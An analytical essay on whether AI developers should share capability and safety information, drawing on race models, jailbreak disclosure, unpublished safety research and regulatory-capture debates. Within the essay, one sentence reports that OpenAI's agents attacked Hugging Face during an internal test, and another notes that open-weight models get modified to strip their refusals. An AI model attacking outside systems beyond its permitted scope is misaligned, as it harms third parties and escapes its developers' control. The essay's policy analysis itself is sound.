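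In a theoretical model of competing states, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This suggests that the leader should hold back safety information that would also help the follower catch up, because sharing it could remove that restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, which also models competing states, suggests a possible trade in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

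Disclosing a jailbreak seems riskier for open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to run, than for closed developers. A closed developer can block the jailbreak on its own servers before describing it to others, but an open-weight developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes how people modify open-weight models to remove their refusals of harmful requests, and many of the modified versions are on Hugging Face. An attacker who can download one doesn't need a jailbreak, so open-weight developers may have less to lose from disclosure than it seems. The modified models are documented, but both conclusions about disclosure are inferences.

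A company's size matters mainly because much of the cost of reporting is fixed. The paper on internal deployments predicts that most of the work will come at the start and that later reports will be fairly cheap for companies that already publish system cards, but it does not measure either cost. If reporting costs $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02 per cent of it, and one with $50 million spends 4 per cent.

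Claims about companies preparing to list their shares rest on reasoning alone. Hiding a serious problem becomes riskier shortly before a listing, because investors who buy shares without knowing about it may sue. But an alarming disclosure at that point could also lower the price investors will pay, whereas a private company with a few large investors can explain an incident to them directly. Voluntary disclosure just before a listing might therefore be a stronger signal than the same disclosure a year earlier, unless the company's lawyers had told it that it had no choice.

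American developers have a particular reason not to share with Chinese ones, since Thurnherr warns that leaks could help a competing state catch up. Chinese developers would gain more from access to the leaders' methods, but they may doubt advice from companies that want to restrict their access to chips. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI supports such restrictions, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. The lobbying is evidence of a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers care less about safety. ByteDance, for example, has set up its own team to study alignment and prepare for risks.

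### When knowing a rival's progress is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

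A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If capabilities are public, the leading team sets its precautions at its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses precautions of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

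The next table shows the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. A higher μ means capability matters more relative to cutting corners.

| Enmity (*e*) | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
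| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The race is safest when teams don't know even their own capability, but no company can choose that. Whether it's safer to keep capabilities private or make them public depends on the other conditions. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from two teams discovering that they are close. When they are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Such wins become rare as μ rises, which is why making capabilities public does the most relative harm in the last row.

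The assumption that the highest score always wins matters a great deal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied two states racing for a dangerous military technology and let luck play a part. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 2, and 88 per cent when *m* is 10. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities are safer than private ones when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. In a less decisive race, cutting corners gains a state little even against a close rival, and a state that learns it is far behind has less reason to try.

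Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated the number of Soviet long-range missiles, and the United States, which believed it was behind, built more than 1,000 by 1965. They think credible disclosure might have prevented this buildup, because in 1961 the Soviet Union had only 4 of these missiles and the United States had 40. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly revealed a small Soviet lead and started a race in space. These cases fit the theory partly because the researchers could decide afterwards which gaps were large and which information was private.

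It is also unclear how much a lead matters in the race between AI developers. Several companies sell similar models, so a small lead doesn't seem to win the whole market. But if a developer could pull permanently ahead by using its model to automate research, a small lead would matter far more, and announcing it would be more dangerous.

In both models, each side chooses its precautions once and can't respond to what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead let two firms change their speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the more capable firm gets ahead of the safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race when this risk is low, but when it is high enough, self-interested firms can restrain themselves because each expects the other to respond if it speeds up. At intermediate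 levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

Secrecy makes this restraint harder to sustain. A firm that can hide its progress for six months can build a six-month lead before its rival reacts, so it has more temptation to break an understanding to go slowly. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour transparency about internal capabilities. They assume that hidden capabilities create no risk until the firm deploys them, which is hard to accept after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Dropping that assumption would probably strengthen the case for transparency to regulators, but a rival that learned of the capabilities might still respond by racing.

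### Seeing a rival's precautions

All three models concern knowledge of capability. None covers what happens when a developer shows rivals how carefully it tests its AI systems or how it controls them. Rosenstock objects to treating "knowledge sharing" as a single amount, and suggests modelling what developers share and how they share it.

An example based on the assumptions of Armstrong and colleagues shows why the difference matters. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and one team leads by 0.3. The leader chooses precautions of 0.6, so there is a 40 per cent chance of disaster. The leader's expected payoff is 0.6 and the follower's is 0.3. If both could prove that they were taking full precautions, the leader would still win, there would be no disaster, and their expected payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5.

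But the follower could then cut its precautions to just under 0.7, overtake the leader and expect almost 0.7 instead of 0.5. A published safety policy won't prevent this, because the leader has to be able to see the cut and respond before the race is over. Continuing access to a rival's safety records would therefore help more than an annual report.

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han provides some evidence that people react to a rival's precautions. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round (p = 0.002 in the fullest analysis). Players were also more likely to switch to safe development after the opponent had chosen it. A developer that shares evidence of good practice might therefore lead its rivals to adopt it, but one that reveals careless practice could make them careless too.

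### Keeping safety research private

Publishing safety research lets other companies use it, and lets outsiders find mistakes and avoid repeating work. A company might also publish out of self-interest. Customers can see which model solves their problem, but they can't easily tell which is less likely to do something harmful, so a serious failure at one company may put them off AI in general rather than send them to a competitor.

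*On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay, lists commercial reasons to withhold safety research. A company may want to be known as the only safe supplier, or to be ready before its rivals when rules tighten. If it has found a technique that works but costs too much to use, it may expect criticism for publishing the technique without adopting it. It may also want to avoid drawing attention to a danger it can't yet fix.

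According to the essay, these motives are partly speculative, and much work goes unpublished for lack of time. Some research should also stay private because it would help attackers or make models more capable, and AI systems may learn bad behaviour by training on descriptions of it. Secrecy could also be useful because a company that can't copy its rivals' safety work has to employ people who understand the subject.

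People who have worked at OpenAI give different accounts of how much of its safety work it publishes. Calvin French-Owen wrote in 2025 that most of it was unpublished, while Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that the company published most of its work on existential risk. Both could be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical problems such as abuse. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk.

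The *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. An Anthropic researcher told the essay's author in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. A few recollections aren't enough to show which company withholds the most. The essay also cites interviews about self-driving cars, in which participants described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. These interviews are better evidence of a commercial motive, but they come from another industry.

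A company gets good publicity from a paper about a technique it already uses, so publishing one reveals little about its character. Publishing an expensive technique reveals more, because a company that doesn't intend to adopt it gives critics a standard the company will fail to meet, while one that does intend to adopt it risks little.

### Do warnings serve the largest firms?

Critics suspect that large AI companies warn of danger because they want rules that hurt their competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". But he thinks the companies' advantages over competitors are fragile, and he warns against letting them form "a safety cartel". He prefers obligations like those in the EU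 AI Act, which the companies don't write.

Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies called for slower development just as Chinese models were undercutting them on price. She thinks the companies have both safety and commercial concerns. Mozilla estimates that leading open-weight models are a little over four months behind the best closed American ones.

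A self-interested warning can still be true, and outside tests are a better way to check it than guesses about motive. Motive matters more when deciding whom to trust. A company gives up little by supporting restrictions on its rivals' chips. Amodei's proposal to let authorities block a dangerous model would also bind Anthropic, although a large company could more easily afford the tests needed for approval than a small one.

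The companies' best reply is that they have delayed their own products and lost revenue. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because some customers will keep paying for an older model and buy the new one later. But if the Mozilla estimate is right, a six-week delay like Anthropic's postponement of training would also use up about a third of its lead over open-weight competitors.

Sincere and insincere developers lose the same revenue by delaying a release. Suppose a delay costs any developer 10 in lost revenue and brings it 4 in reputation. An insincere developer won't delay. A sincere one that values the harm it may prevent at 8 will, because 4 plus 8 is more than 10. Now suppose that delaying also helps persuade lawmakers to adopt rules that shut out competitors, which is worth another 8. The insincere developer now gains 12 and loses 10, so it delays too. The dispute over regulatory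 capture is therefore partly about the size of this reward, which nobody has measured.

Accurate outside scrutiny can make the costs differ between safe and unsafe developers. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) modelled customers who rely on the press to tell safe products from unsafe ones. Suppose all customers follow reports that are right with probability *q*, and each sale is worth *b*. A developer then earns more by being safe if the extra cost of safety is less than (2*q* − 1)*b*. If each sale is worth 10, the developer will pay up to 8 for safety when reports are right 90 per cent of the time, but only 2 when they are right 60 per cent of the time. A developer that only pretends to be safe loses more customers as reporting improves.

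Outsiders judging a delay would also need to know what the developer does with the model during it. An insincere company could postpone the public release while using the model to speed up its own research. It would still lose sales, but it would gain the kind of hidden lead that Fudenberg and Koh worry about. A company that also stops using the model internally gives up that advantage, and an embedded evaluator could confirm this without revealing to competitors how capable the model is.
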